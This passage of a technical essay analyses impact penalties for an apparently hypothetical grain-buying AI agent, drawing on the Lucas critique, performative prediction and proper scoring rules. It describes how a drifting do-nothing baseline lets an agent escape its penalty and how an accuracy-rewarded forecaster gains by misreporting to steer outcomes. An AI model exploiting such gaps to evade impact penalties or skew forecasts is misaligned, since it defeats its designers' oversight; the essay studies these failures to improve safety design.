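| None | 7 | 3 |
| −0.5 points | 6 | 2 |

In the last row, a higher forecast lowers the price, perhaps because farmers bring more grain to market. The false forecast then partly cancels the agent's own effect on the price, so the price moves less than it would have with an honest forecast.

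The middle row has the same result as rewriting the world model to predict 7% either way. The penalty is 0, and the price moves only by the 3 points that the purchase itself adds.

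## Why a do-nothing forecast fails when the agent's policy changes

The formula y = 2 + 0.5f + a separates the agent's effect on the price of grain from everything else that moves it. In practice, the agent's world model would have to estimate those numbers from market records, most of which would come from months when the agent was buying. A forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing would then use data from one policy to predict the results of another. Economists had the same problem in the 1970s, when they used models fitted under past government policies to predict the results of new ones.

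### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), described the standard model of the time as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy and other outside influences, ε is chance, and θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists put each one into x and kept θ fixed. But θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on the policy they expect. If the policy changes and people know it, θ changes too. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", an argument now known as the Lucas critique.

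One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy new machines. Earlier estimates had treated every credit as permanent. Lucas assumed that capital costs 14% a year and that machines wear out by 15% a year. For each dollar of credit, a firm that buys now is $1.14 better off by next year. If the credit is permanent, the firm also loses 85 cents, because the 85% of the machine that has not worn out will compete with new machines bought with the same credit, so its net gain is only 29 cents.

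Now suppose firms know that a credit lasts one year and then disappears for five years on average. A firm that buys during the credit expects no second-hand loss, so it gains the full $1.14. A firm that buys in a year without the credit runs a one-in-five risk that the credit will return and cost it 85 cents, an expected loss of 17 cents. Switching the credit on therefore raises the expected benefit of buying by $1.31, about 4.5 times what the permanent-credit model predicts. The machines and the tax law are the same in both cases, and only the firms' expectations differ.

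The critique depends on the difference between reduced-form and structural models. A reduced-form model describes how variables moved together under the policies that produced the data. A structural model is built from things that should stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and is used to predict how people would behave under the new policy. Lucas proposed replacing the fixed parameters θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule, and estimating how behaviour depends on the rule.

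He also warned that accurate forecasts are not evidence that a model can evaluate policies. Forecasters in his day got good results partly by adjusting their equations whenever recent forecasts had been consistently too high or too low. This kept their forecasts accurate for a few months, but it didn't help them predict the effects of a new policy.

### Missing data on inaction

Suppose the grain agent has bought in every month on record, always with a push of 3, while publishing a range of different forecasts. The price has then always risen by 2 + 0.5f + 3, so a model fitted to the record learns

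y = 5 + 0.5f.

This equation predicts every recorded month perfectly. But if the agent uses it to find the self-consistent do-nothing forecast, it gets 10 (because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10) instead of the true figure, 4.

An agent trying to escape the penalty would also publish 10, but this agent has only fitted a model in the ordinary way. As long as it keeps buying, the data from each new month will fit the model, so the agent is in a self-confirming equilibrium.

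More records of the same kind would not help, because they determine only the total of 5 points. A model that attributes 2 points to the market and 3 to the agent fits the records perfectly. A model that attributes 4 to the market and 1 to the agent fits them just as well, but its do-nothing figure is 8.

*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) describes a similar gap in macroeconomics. Thomas Sargent showed in 1976 that two models can fit the data equally well under the current policy even if only one of them would still hold after the policy changed. In 2011, John Cochrane made the related point that, in the standard theory, inflation stays stable because of how the central bank would respond if inflation left its normal path. Inflation never leaves that path in the theory, so the data never include the response.

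The gap is smaller if the agent's orders vary in size, because the model can then compare months with large and small orders and extrapolate to an order of zero. This works only if the sizes varied for reasons unrelated to the price. Trial months in which the agent orders nothing would supply the missing data directly.

### When traders adapt to the agent

The second failure can happen even if the model starts out correct. Suppose the record includes enough idle months for the model to learn the true formula, with a do-nothing figure of 4. The designers then add a penalty on the gap between the price and the forecast. The agent starts trying to keep the price close to its forecasts, for example by selling grain from its warehouses when the price rises too fast. Traders notice that the forecasts have become more reliable and give them more weight, so each point of forecast now adds 0.75 points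 to the price instead of 0.5.

The penalty has changed the agent's policy, and the new policy has made the penalty's baseline wrong. The true do-nothing figure is now 8, because 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 8. It has doubled, although neither the harvest nor demand has changed. If the agent still publishes 4 and buys without defending the forecast, the price rises 2 + 3 + 3 = 8% and the penalty is 16, even though the purchase still adds only 3 points.

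The two failures can also occur together.

| Price effect of each point of forecast | True do-nothing figure | Figure from a record in which the agent always bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 10 |
| 0.75 points | 8 | 20 |

The figure of 8 assumes that traders keep trusting the forecasts, which is reasonable if the agent pauses for one month without telling anyone. If the company announced that the agent was leaving the market for good, traders would have no reason to give its forecasts extra weight, and the figure would fall back towards 4. Lucas drew the same distinction for government policy. When a government changes policy without announcing a pattern, people learn of it slowly and their response is hard to predict, but economists have some hope of forecasting the response to an announced rule that everyone understands.

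The choice of baseline therefore matters again. A step-by-step baseline represents a brief pause, so it should use 8. A never-deployed baseline represents a market in which traders never learned to rely on the agent, so it should use 4. If the agent publishes 8 and buys, the price rises 11%, and the penalty is 9 under the first baseline and 49 under the second. The penalties differ because the step-by-step baseline leaves out one effect of the agent's presence, the traders' added reliance on it.

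Frequent refitting would let the model keep up with the traders if their behavior changed slowly. Lucas called the hope that such changes are always slow "false and misleading". One of his examples is a temporary income tax surcharge. People know it will end, so they cut their spending by less than their income falls, and the share of income they spend rises at once. Similarly, if the food company announced that its agent would defend every forecast, traders might change their response the same day.

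### The critique applied to learned world models

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) restates the critique as a claim about machine learning. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models are the structural models that central banks and academic economists commonly use.

Xu's proposition concerns an environment whose next state depends on the current state, the action and chance, so the policy affects the next state only through the action it selects. A world model that has learned this relation can predict a new policy's results by substituting the new actions. A model that has learned only the combined result of the environment and the old policy is wrong by however much the new actions change the outcome. In the grain market, the first model has learned 2 + 0.5f + a, so setting a to 0 gives the do-nothing forecast. The second has learned only 5 + 0.5f, so its prediction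 is 3 points too high at any given forecast f, and 6 points too high once it has solved for the self-consistent forecast.

The proposition assumes that the first model has already learned the effect of the action, but a model cannot learn this from a record in which the action never varies. Xu also notes that the result does not fully cover variables that depend on what people expect. For those variables, the relation changes with the policy, as when the traders' response rises to 0.75. The only remedy is to solve the structural model again under the new policy.

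Xu tested five types of model, from a simple linear one to transformers, in simulated economies. Each model learned under one policy and then had to predict the economy one step ahead under another. Under the original policy, the errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08, scaled by how much each variable normally varies. The table gives the range of errors across the five models for three of the policy changes, first for models trained only on the old policy and then for models trained on the same amount of data from various simulated policies and shocks.

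| Change of policy | Trained on the old policy | Trained on a range of policies |
|---|---|---|
| The central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19–0.21 | 0.06–0.14 |
| The government spends more, and changes in its spending last longer | 0.69–2.91 | 0.02–0.30 |
| Starting a firm costs 30% less | 12.9–18.9 | 0.03–0.72 |

The errors were large only when the new policy moved the economy outside the range of the data used to fit the models. Lowering the cost of entry, for example, raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. Under a stricter central bank, the economy stayed within that range, so the old models were still fairly accurate.

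An error that is small on this scale could still ruin an impact penalty. If the monthly price rise normally varies by 10 points, an error of 0.2 is 2 points, which is two-thirds of the 3-point effect the penalty is supposed to measure.

Broader training helped because the simulated policies covered a range that included the tested ones. Xu says the experiments do not show whether the economic structure mattered or whether any equally broad data would have worked. A designer with a structural model of the grain market could use the same method by simulating months without the agent and training on them. But the do-nothing forecast would be only as good as the simulation, and there would be no real months without the agent to check it against.

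### Interventions too small to notice

People adapt only if they notice that policy has changed. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, used this point to defend predictions from fitted models. They split the effect of a policy action into a direct effect, which occurs while people still believe that the same policy is in force, and an expectations effect, which follows when they change that belief. An intervention is modest if its direct effect stays well below two standard deviations of the effects that policy normally has.

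In the simulated economy, the central bank switches at random between slow and fast money growth. The public cannot see which policy is in force and infers it from past money growth. The table shows what happened to output four years after the bank began adding extra money while still following the slow-growth policy. Both effects are in standard deviations of the normal direct effect, and the total amount of money added is the same in the first and last rows.

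| Monthly addition, in standard deviations | Direct effect | Expectations effect |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| ⅓ for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 for 4 months, then nothing | 0.22 | −0.17 |

In the first case, a model that ignored expectations would predict a boom that did not happen, because the public gradually became almost certain that the bank had switched policies, and the two effects cancelled out. In the last case, people reached that conclusion within months but abandoned it when the burst ended. Small, persistent interventions were therefore more likely to make the model fail than large, brief ones. The result also depends on how different the possible policies are. When Leeper and Zha set the two policies closer together, to match American data, the expectations effect in the first case shrank to −0.06. They found that many of the actions the Federal Reserve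 routinely considers are modest.

Economists still rely on this argument. *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses* (2025) accepts that the Lucas critique applies to its fixed coefficients and calls them most credible for modest interventions. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study how a central bank should choose an interest-rate path when it is unsure of its estimates. In one version of their method, the bank surprises the public in every period. They defend this version for small surprises over short horizons, citing Leeper and Zha. But when they applied it to American policy from the start of 2006, the recommended path needed large surprises for several consecutive quarters, which they say makes the assumption less credible. In their other version, the bank announces the path in advance, so it has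 to surprise the public only once.

### Whether a penalty can protect its own baseline

If an impact penalty keeps the agent's actions small enough, traders may never notice the agent. Their response would then stay at 0.5, and the do-nothing figure of 4, on which the penalty depends, would remain correct.

This reasoning is circular if the baseline is wrong, because the agent measures its impact as distance from that baseline. If the do-nothing forecast is 10, a push of 3 appears to have no impact, so the penalty doesn't restrain it. A small measured impact is evidence of a small real impact only if the designer has an independent reason to trust the baseline.

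Even with a correct baseline, the penalty may encourage the wrong kind of small action. If it sums the squares of the monthly pushes, Leeper and Zha's 48 additions of ⅔ would score about 21, and their four additions of 8 would score 256. The penalty would be 12 times as high for the brief burst, although the persistent additions did far more to change people's behaviour. A penalty on the total push would score both the same, at 32, but it still would not penalise persistence itself.

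The modest-intervention argument also doesn't make up for missing data on inaction. It compares an intervention with the normal variation in policy, and an agent that always pushes by 3 has no variation. If its monthly pushes instead averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1, doing nothing for a month would be a departure of three standard deviations, which is not modest. With a standard deviation of 2, the departure would be only 1.5 standard deviations, and the estimate would be easier to defend. The steadier and more predictable an agent's buying is, the harder it is to estimate what would happen if it bought nothing.

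The argument gives some support to a step-by-step baseline. A one-month pause is brief, so traders would probably not revise their view of the agent before it ended. A never-deployed baseline assumes the agent is permanently absent, which would change the traders' behaviour.

### How much the critique matters, and whether structural models are stable

Economists disagree about how large the problem is in practice. Vansteenberghe reports that Glenn Rudebusch, in 2005, found the critique to be of modest importance for models of monetary policy and doubted that the statistical tests were simply too weak to detect it. Jesper Lindé concluded in 2001 that a standard test could not detect it in samples of realistic size. If a designer checks a few years of monthly grain prices and finds no change in the traders' response, the sample may therefore be too small to reveal one.

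Vansteenberghe also describes a case where a policy change does seem to have altered an estimated relation. The Phillips curve links inflation to unemployment or spare capacity, and its estimated slope has flattened over time. McLeay and Tenreyro argued in 2020 that central banks caused this by getting better at stabilising inflation. If a bank offsets every movement in inflation, the data will show little connection between inflation and anything else, even if the connection is still there.

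A grain agent that defended its forecasts perfectly would have the same effect on its own records. Because the price would equal the forecast every month, the fitted relation would be y = f. Every forecast is self-consistent under that equation, so the model could not produce a do-nothing figure.

Structural models are the usual answer to Lucas's critique, but they can be unstable too. Vansteenberghe reports that in 2003 Estrella and Fuhrer tested several models across known changes in American monetary policy. Some of the models in which people look ahead, as Lucas recommended, were less stable than simpler ones based on past behaviour. More generally, data from a single policy cannot show that a parameter would stay the same under a different one.

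One likely weakness is the assumption of rational expectations, under which everyone in the model knows the true probabilities of future events. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, consider this unrealistic for large economies, because each person would have to predict how everyone else will behave. But they add that fixing people's beliefs from outside the model exposes it to a version of the Lucas critique, since beliefs should change when policy does. The model therefore needs to describe how people learn. For the grain market, it must specify how many months of defended forecasts it takes before traders rely on them more, and how quickly that trust fades.

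Simulated traders could provide such an account. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) describes economic simulations in which people observe the current policy and learn to adjust to it. In one, households see the tax rates and choose how much to work and save, while a simulated government searches for better rates. Evans and colleagues say this helps mitigate the critique. A similar simulation of the grain market could train traders both with and without the purchasing agent, but the designer would still have to specify what the traders want and what they can see.

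Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas's method is open to his own critique. Leeper and Zha explain that Lucas's examples treat a policy change as a surprise that happens only once. But if governments do change their policies, sensible people will expect further changes and allow for them in advance. Grain traders who suspect that the agent might one day stop buying will do the same. Their response of 0.75 already reflects how likely they think that is, so a structural model of the market would have to include their expectations about the agent's absence as well as its presence.

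## Where repeated updating of the baseline settles

A do-nothing forecast can go wrong even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose the food company refits its baseline in the simplest way, by publishing last month's price rise as this month's do-nothing forecast. The agent buys the same amount every month, pushing the price up by 3, and traders respond as before, so the price rises by 5 + 0.5f when the forecast is f. The first forecast is 4, which is correct.

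| Month | Published forecast | Price rise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 9.25 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 9.25 | 9.63 | 0.14 |
| Later months | Approaches 10 | Approaches 10 | Approaches 0 |

Each gap is half the previous one, so each penalty is a quarter of the previous one. The agent's total penalty over all time is 9/(1 − ¼) = 12. If the forecast were held at 4, the penalty would be 9 every month, or 900 over 100 months.

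The forecast settles at 10. An agent trying to escape the penalty would announce the same figure, and a model fitted to a record in which the agent always bought would also predict it. Each refit is pure learning in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense, but repeated refitting reaches the same forecast that steering would have reached in one step.

The refitted baseline also penalises the agent for stopping its purchases and letting the price return to normal, although the penalty was meant to discourage it from moving the price. If the agent buys nothing once the forecast has reached 10, the price rises 7% and the penalty is 9. If it stays out of the market, the forecast falls back to 4 over the following months, and the agent incurs further penalties totalling 12.

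### Stable and optimal predictors

A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use. In the notation used earlier, where D(θ) is the distribution of data under predictor θ and ℓ is the error, a stable predictor θ_PS satisfies

θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A performatively optimal predictor θ_PO satisfies

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

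The definitions of stability and optimality differ only in the data we use to judge a predictor. We test for stability by holding the data fixed and asking whether another predictor would fit them better, whereas for optimality we judge every predictor on the data it would itself produce. Retraining a stable predictor returns the same predictor, so its owner never sees a reason to change it.

The biased coin from earlier has one stable forecast, 64.3%, and one optimal forecast, 75%. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps refitting will forecast 60%, then 63%, then 63.9%, and settle at 64.3%. Refitting never leads to 75%, because each refit uses only the data from the previous forecast and doesn't account for the effect of the next one.

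In the grain market, a forecast of 10 is both stable and optimal because it has no error. "Optimal" here means only that the error is as small as possible. Neither definition depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing, so neither favours 4.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under conditions on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly people respond. If the predictor moves by a distance d, the data move by at most εd.
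- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the error curve changes when the data move by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the error curve can have. The larger it is, the more sharply the error rises on either side of the best fit.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable predictor, and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

If two predictors are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their error curves differ by at most βεd. Each curve has a curvature of at least γ, so the two best fits are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two predictors by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated rounds make all predictors converge to the same point.

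In the grain market, the error is (y − f)², where y is the price and f is the forecast. Its slope with respect to the forecast is 2(f − y), which changes by 2 for each point of y and by 2 for each point of f, so β and γ are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The condition is therefore met if each point of forecast moves the price by less than 1 point. If each point moves the price by 0.5, forecasts of 4 and 7, which are 3 points apart, lead to refits of 7 and 8.5, which are 1.5 apart.

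In the next table, the response varies while the push stays at 3. The constant in the price formula also changes, so that 4 is always a correct do-nothing forecast.

| Effect on the price of each extra point of forecast | Self-consistent forecast when the agent buys | Result of refitting from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Reaches 7 in one step |
| +0.5 points | 10 | Approaches 10 |
| +0.9 points | 34 | Approaches 34 slowly |
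| +1 point | None | Climbs 3 points a month without end |
| +1.2 points | −11 | Climbs faster each month |
| −1 point | 5.5 | Alternates between 7 and 4 |

At +1, no stable forecast exists, which is possible because this formula puts no bounds on the price. At +1.2 and −1, there is exactly one stable forecast, but refitting never converges to it. In the first three rows, refitting converges, but never to 4.

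A forecaster can also move only part of the way towards the latest outcome. With a response of −1, going halfway from 4 to 7 reaches the stable forecast, 5.5, in one step. But with a response of +1, halfway steps still climb 1.5 points a month. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues studied partial steps in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) and found that once ε reaches γ/β, no step size works in some cases.

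Economists who study how people learn to forecast have a similar condition. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that when people update their forecasts in ever smaller steps and a single coefficient links the average forecast to the outcome, learning converges if that coefficient is below 1. Any negative coefficient, however large, meets this condition.

The retraining theorem applies only where its convexity condition holds. A single published number meets this condition, but ordinary linear regression does not unless the engineer adds a term that penalises large coefficients, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. A grain forecast that uses linear regression on rainfall and stock levels without that term would therefore fall outside the theorem. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023),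 in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, extended the guarantee to non-convex error curves by changing the assumption about how the data respond.

### When the baseline changes the agent's decisions

So far the agent has bought every month regardless of the penalty. Now suppose that it buys only when buying gives the higher total, that a typical order adds 6 to u, and that the agent predicts prices correctly.

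Forecasts of 4% and 10% are both stable. At a forecast of 4%, buying gives 6 − 9 = −3 and doing nothing gives 0, so the agent doesn't buy. The price rises 4%, and the refitted forecast is still 4%. At a forecast of 10%, buying gives 6 with no penalty and doing nothing gives −9, so the agent buys. The price rises 10%, and the refitted forecast is still 10%.

One unusual month can move the market from the first to the second. Suppose a shortage makes one order worth 20. The agent buys, incurs a penalty of 9, and the price rises 7%. The next month's order is again worth only 6, but the forecast is now 7%. Buying gives 6 − 2.25 = 3.75, and doing nothing gives −2.25, because the price would then rise only 5.5%. The agent buys again, and keeps buying every month as the forecast rises towards 10%.

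The theorem's guarantee of a single stable forecast does not apply here, even though traders still respond by 0.5, because the agent's decision is now part of the response. The agent buys whenever the forecast is above 5, so the outcome jumps by 3 points there, and a response with a jump has no finite sensitivity.

Such jumps are common when people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo's example is a school system that gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. In Wisconsin's public schools, graduation rates jumped at the cutoff.

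### Slow drift

Refitting can also fail to settle when the agent's push keeps growing. Suppose the food company expands, and the push rises by 0.5 points a month, from 0.5 in the first month to 50 in the hundredth. The baseline is again last month's price rise, starting from 4.

The gaps are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Each is half the previous gap plus 0.5, so they approach 1 but never reach it. Over 100 months, the monthly price rise climbs from 4% to 103%, yet each month's penalty stays below 1 and the total is about 98. With the forecast held at 4, the last month alone would carry a penalty of 50² = 2,500. Real traders would not keep responding linearly for that long, but the penalty would not stop the climb.

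Slower growth reduces the total penalty further. An agent that jumped straight to a push of 50 and stayed there would incur a total penalty of about 3,333. If it took 1,000 months to get there, the total would be about 10, because there would be ten times as many steps as in the 100-month case and each would incur about a hundredth of the penalty. If the penalty used the unsquared gap, growing slowly would not reduce the total, which would be about 100 at any speed. Even then, the agent would be penalized once for each point of increase and not for keeping the price high afterwards.

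As with standing orders, training can favour gradual changes even if the agent doesn't plan them.

Drift incurs a larger penalty when the baseline draws on more past months. The table compares a baseline that uses only last month's price rise with one that averages the rises from every past month.

| Baseline | Total penalty for a constant push of 3 over 100 months | Penalty in month 100 when the push grows by 0.5 a month |
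|---|---|---|
| Last month's price rise | 12 | 1 |
| Average of all past months | 23 | About 1,100 |
| Held at 4 | 900 | 2,500 |

Averaging works well against the growing push because the average lags further behind each month. It does little against a constant push, because the forecast still approaches 10, though more slowly, and reaches about 9.7 after 100 months. Holding the forecast at 4 works in both cases, but only if the designer knows the right figure and that figure never changes for other reasons, such as a bad harvest.

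### Why a good fit is weak evidence

An auditor who doubted the forecast of 10 would probably check it against the price records, and it would pass. Perdomo, who showed how to find accurate randomised forecasts however outcomes respond to them, also studied how strict such a check can be. A simple check compares the average forecast with the average outcome. Multicalibration, a stricter property, requires the two averages to match within many overlapping groups, such as months after a poor harvest or months with a high forecast.

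An efficient algorithm can provably meet the stricter standard too, for large collections of groups. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds of data. Even these checks therefore cannot reveal the forecaster's influence.

For yes-or-no events, Perdomo also proved that multicalibrated forecasts are performatively stable, but such forecasts can still be poor. In his one-point-jump example, random forecasts around 50% pass every check that varies continuously with the forecast, yet they have large error and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

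Stricter checks fail in the grain market because the auditor has no records from an idle month, so grouping the records differently doesn't help.

Retraining can even make a predictor steadily worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example that uses a different error measure. In one version, the predictor is a number θ between −10 and 10, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the error is −θz + θ²/2, where lower is better. The best fit for a given z is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 10, the predictor moves to 7.5, then 5.6, and gradually approaches 0.

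The performative risk, −0.25θ², rises from −25 at the start to −14.1 after one retraining and −7.9 after two, and it ends at 0, the worst value in the range. The convergence condition holds throughout, since β and γ are both 1 and the sensitivity is 0.75. In this family of examples, retraining leads to the worst predictor whenever the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal predictors lie close together if the error changes slowly enough as the data change. In the example, their limit on that distance is too loose to rule anything out. Miller and colleagues compare a stable predictor to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed but cannot tell whether those ideas are reasonable outside it.

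### Guarantees without assumptions about the response

In February 2026, Farina and Perdomo removed the conditions on how people respond. Their result concerns online algorithms, which update a forecast after every observation, and uses the idea of regret. An algorithm's regret is its total error minus the total error of the best single forecast, chosen in hindsight, on the same outcomes. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the outcomes are.

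Suppose a forecaster runs any no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks at random among the T predictors it produced. This random mixture is provably performatively stable, up to an error of at most the regret divided by T. The proof relies on no-regret algorithms working even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts is no harder to predict than such an opponent. The remaining chance differences between observed and expected outcomes average out.

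The mixture matters because a single stable predictor may not exist. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 for low forecasts and 0 for high ones, so repeating the latest outcome never settles, but averaging all past outcomes makes the forecasts converge to ½. Even when a single stable predictor does exist, it can be impractical to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-complete once the response is strong enough to break the retraining condition. PPAD-complete problems have no known efficient algorithm.

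The result also covers several forecasters whose predictions affect one another. The earlier guarantee for that case held only if the squares of the forecasters' εβ/γ values summed to less than 1, so four forecasters at 0.5 each would fail. The new guarantee has no such limit. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from September 2026, extends the approach to agents that learn what to do as well as what to predict, for a weaker form of stability that it calls local.

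None of this brings the grain forecast back to 4. Averaging all past price rises is a no-regret algorithm for squared error when outcomes are bounded, yet its forecast settles at 10. Regret compares forecasts on the prices that actually occurred. Once the price is rising 10% a month, a forecast of 4 has a squared error of 36, so it scores much worse than a forecast of 10, even though 4 is the correct figure for what would happen if the AI did nothing.

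Farina and Perdomo argue that their result explains why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. But the result doesn't rule out drift. They extend the guarantee to outcomes that depend on the whole history, and call a sequence of forecasts stable if no fixed forecast would have had a lower average error, apart from a difference that vanishes over time. The drifting grain baseline easily meets this definition. Its average error over 100 months is just under 1, while the best fixed forecast, about 53.5, would have had an average error of about 833.

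### Beliefs that experience never corrects

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the game-theoretic concept of self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. In such an equilibrium, an agent's beliefs are correct about whatever its own behaviour lets it observe, but may be wrong about everything else. The grain agent with a forecast of 10% is an example if it believes the price would also rise 10% in a month without its purchase, when the true figure is 7%. It would learn this if it skipped a month's purchase, but it sees no reason to because it believes that buying carries no penalty.

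A few idle months would correct this agent if its model can represent the agent's effect on the price, but some models can't. Suppose the model predicts the same price rise whether or not the agent buys, and treats any difference as chance. The company makes the agent sit out one month in four and publishes the model's best fit as the forecast, which settles at 8.5%. The price rises 9.25% when the agent buys and 6.25% when it doesn't, so the errors of +0.75 and −2.25 cancel on average. The penalty for buying is about 0.56 instead of 9. Keeping the same schedule for longer would not change the fit.

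Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, describes this second kind of error. The agent chooses among a limited set of models, which may all be wrong. In equilibrium, it takes the actions that are best according to its beliefs, and it favours the models closest to the truth on the data its actions generate. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. An action it never takes has no weight, so a model can be completely wrong about that action and still count as the best fit.

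Not every learner reaches such an equilibrium. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed that a learner's beliefs eventually depend on how often it has taken each action. Those beliefs determine its next action, which changes the frequencies. If the learner's behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but in some cases the learner keeps switching between actions forever. The share of time it spends on each action may then settle or keep changing.

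Rawat applies both economic ideas to learned world models. An agent fits a model, plans with it, acts, and refits the model to the results. This process settles when the model agrees with the data generated by the agent's own policy. If the set of possible models includes the true one, the main risk is that learning never converges. If the set leaves out the true model, which Rawat considers the normal case for neural networks, the agent can settle on a wrong model and a poor policy, and the data it collects will never reveal the error.

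Schaab and Scheidegger (2026), in *Equilibrium World Models*, found a similar problem in software that solves economic models. The software trains a neural network to satisfy the model's equations, but usually checks them only in situations that the network's own simulated decisions lead to. The solution can then be accurate in ordinary times and wrong after a rare disaster. Running more simulations of ordinary times doesn't help, because they seldom or never reach the disaster.

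Their remedy is to also check the equations in rare, stressed and hypothetical situations. In a simple growth model with rare disasters, this cut the errors after a disaster by about a factor of ten. In a larger model of several countries, their method reached a verified solution from nearly all of its random starting points, while the usual method reached one from none. Schaab and Scheidegger call the link to self-confirming equilibrium an analogy, since their software has no mistaken beliefs about the economy. It contains the exact rules for how the economy moves from one state to the next, so it can simulate a disaster correctly whenever it needs one. A purchasing agent has to learn how the market moves, so any idle month it simulates comes from the same model whose do-nothing forecast is in doubt.

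## Training a forecaster that gains nothing from its influence

So far, the same agent has made the forecasts, bought the grain and incurred the penalty. The food company could instead get its forecasts from a separate model that buys nothing and earns reward only for accuracy. That model's reward would not depend directly on whether the price was high or low. But if traders read its forecasts, it might still earn more reward by issuing forecasts that make the price easier to predict.

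### Rewarding accuracy

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome gets its highest expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if any other report has a lower expected score. Negative squared error and the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome are both strictly proper. Developers use the logarithmic score to train language models to predict text.

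Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what such rules reward when the forecast affects the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, every strictly proper rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where p is the reported probability, q is the true one, S is the expected score, G is a curve that bends upwards and g is its slope. The right-hand side is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. Each such line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q.

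If the forecast affects the event, q becomes R(p), where R is the response function. Raising the forecast slightly then changes the expected score at the rate

g′(p)(R(p) − p) + g(p)R′(p),

where a dash means the slope. The part before the plus sign rewards accuracy and is zero when the forecast is self-consistent. The part after it rewards the forecaster for moving the event's probability. At a self-consistent forecast only that part remains, so the forecaster can gain by reporting something else, unless the forecast has no influence there or G is flat. Under squared error, G is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for response functions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best report is almost never a self-consistent forecast between 0 and 100%.

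Setting the rate to zero gives the size of the misreport. Under squared error, it is

p − R(p) = R′(p)(p − ½).

The misreport for the earlier biased coin, which has a slope of 0.3 and a best forecast of 75%, is 0.3 × (75 − 50) = 7.5 percentage points. The misreport cannot exceed half the slope, which is 15 points for this coin. When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line responses with two outcomes, the worst cases reached that limit for slopes up to 0.5. In the 948 random responses they generated with five outcomes, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

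A designer who knows an upper limit on the slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the misreport for a yes-or-no event as small as they like. If g(p) = e^(kp), the misreport is R′(p)/k, so with a slope of 0.5 and k = 50 it is 1 percentage point. But the same small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,200 times as much near 67% as near 50%, so a model trained with this rule might learn almost nothing about events near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, which grows exponentially as the designer demands more accuracy. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee, and some error remains, roughly in proportion to the slope when the slope is small.

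Nearly honest forecasters can still prefer some self-consistent forecasts to others. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and announcing a probability of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that the actual probability. A self-consistent forecast p scores G(p). Under the exponential scoring rule, G rises with p, so the AI would do best by announcing about 90%.

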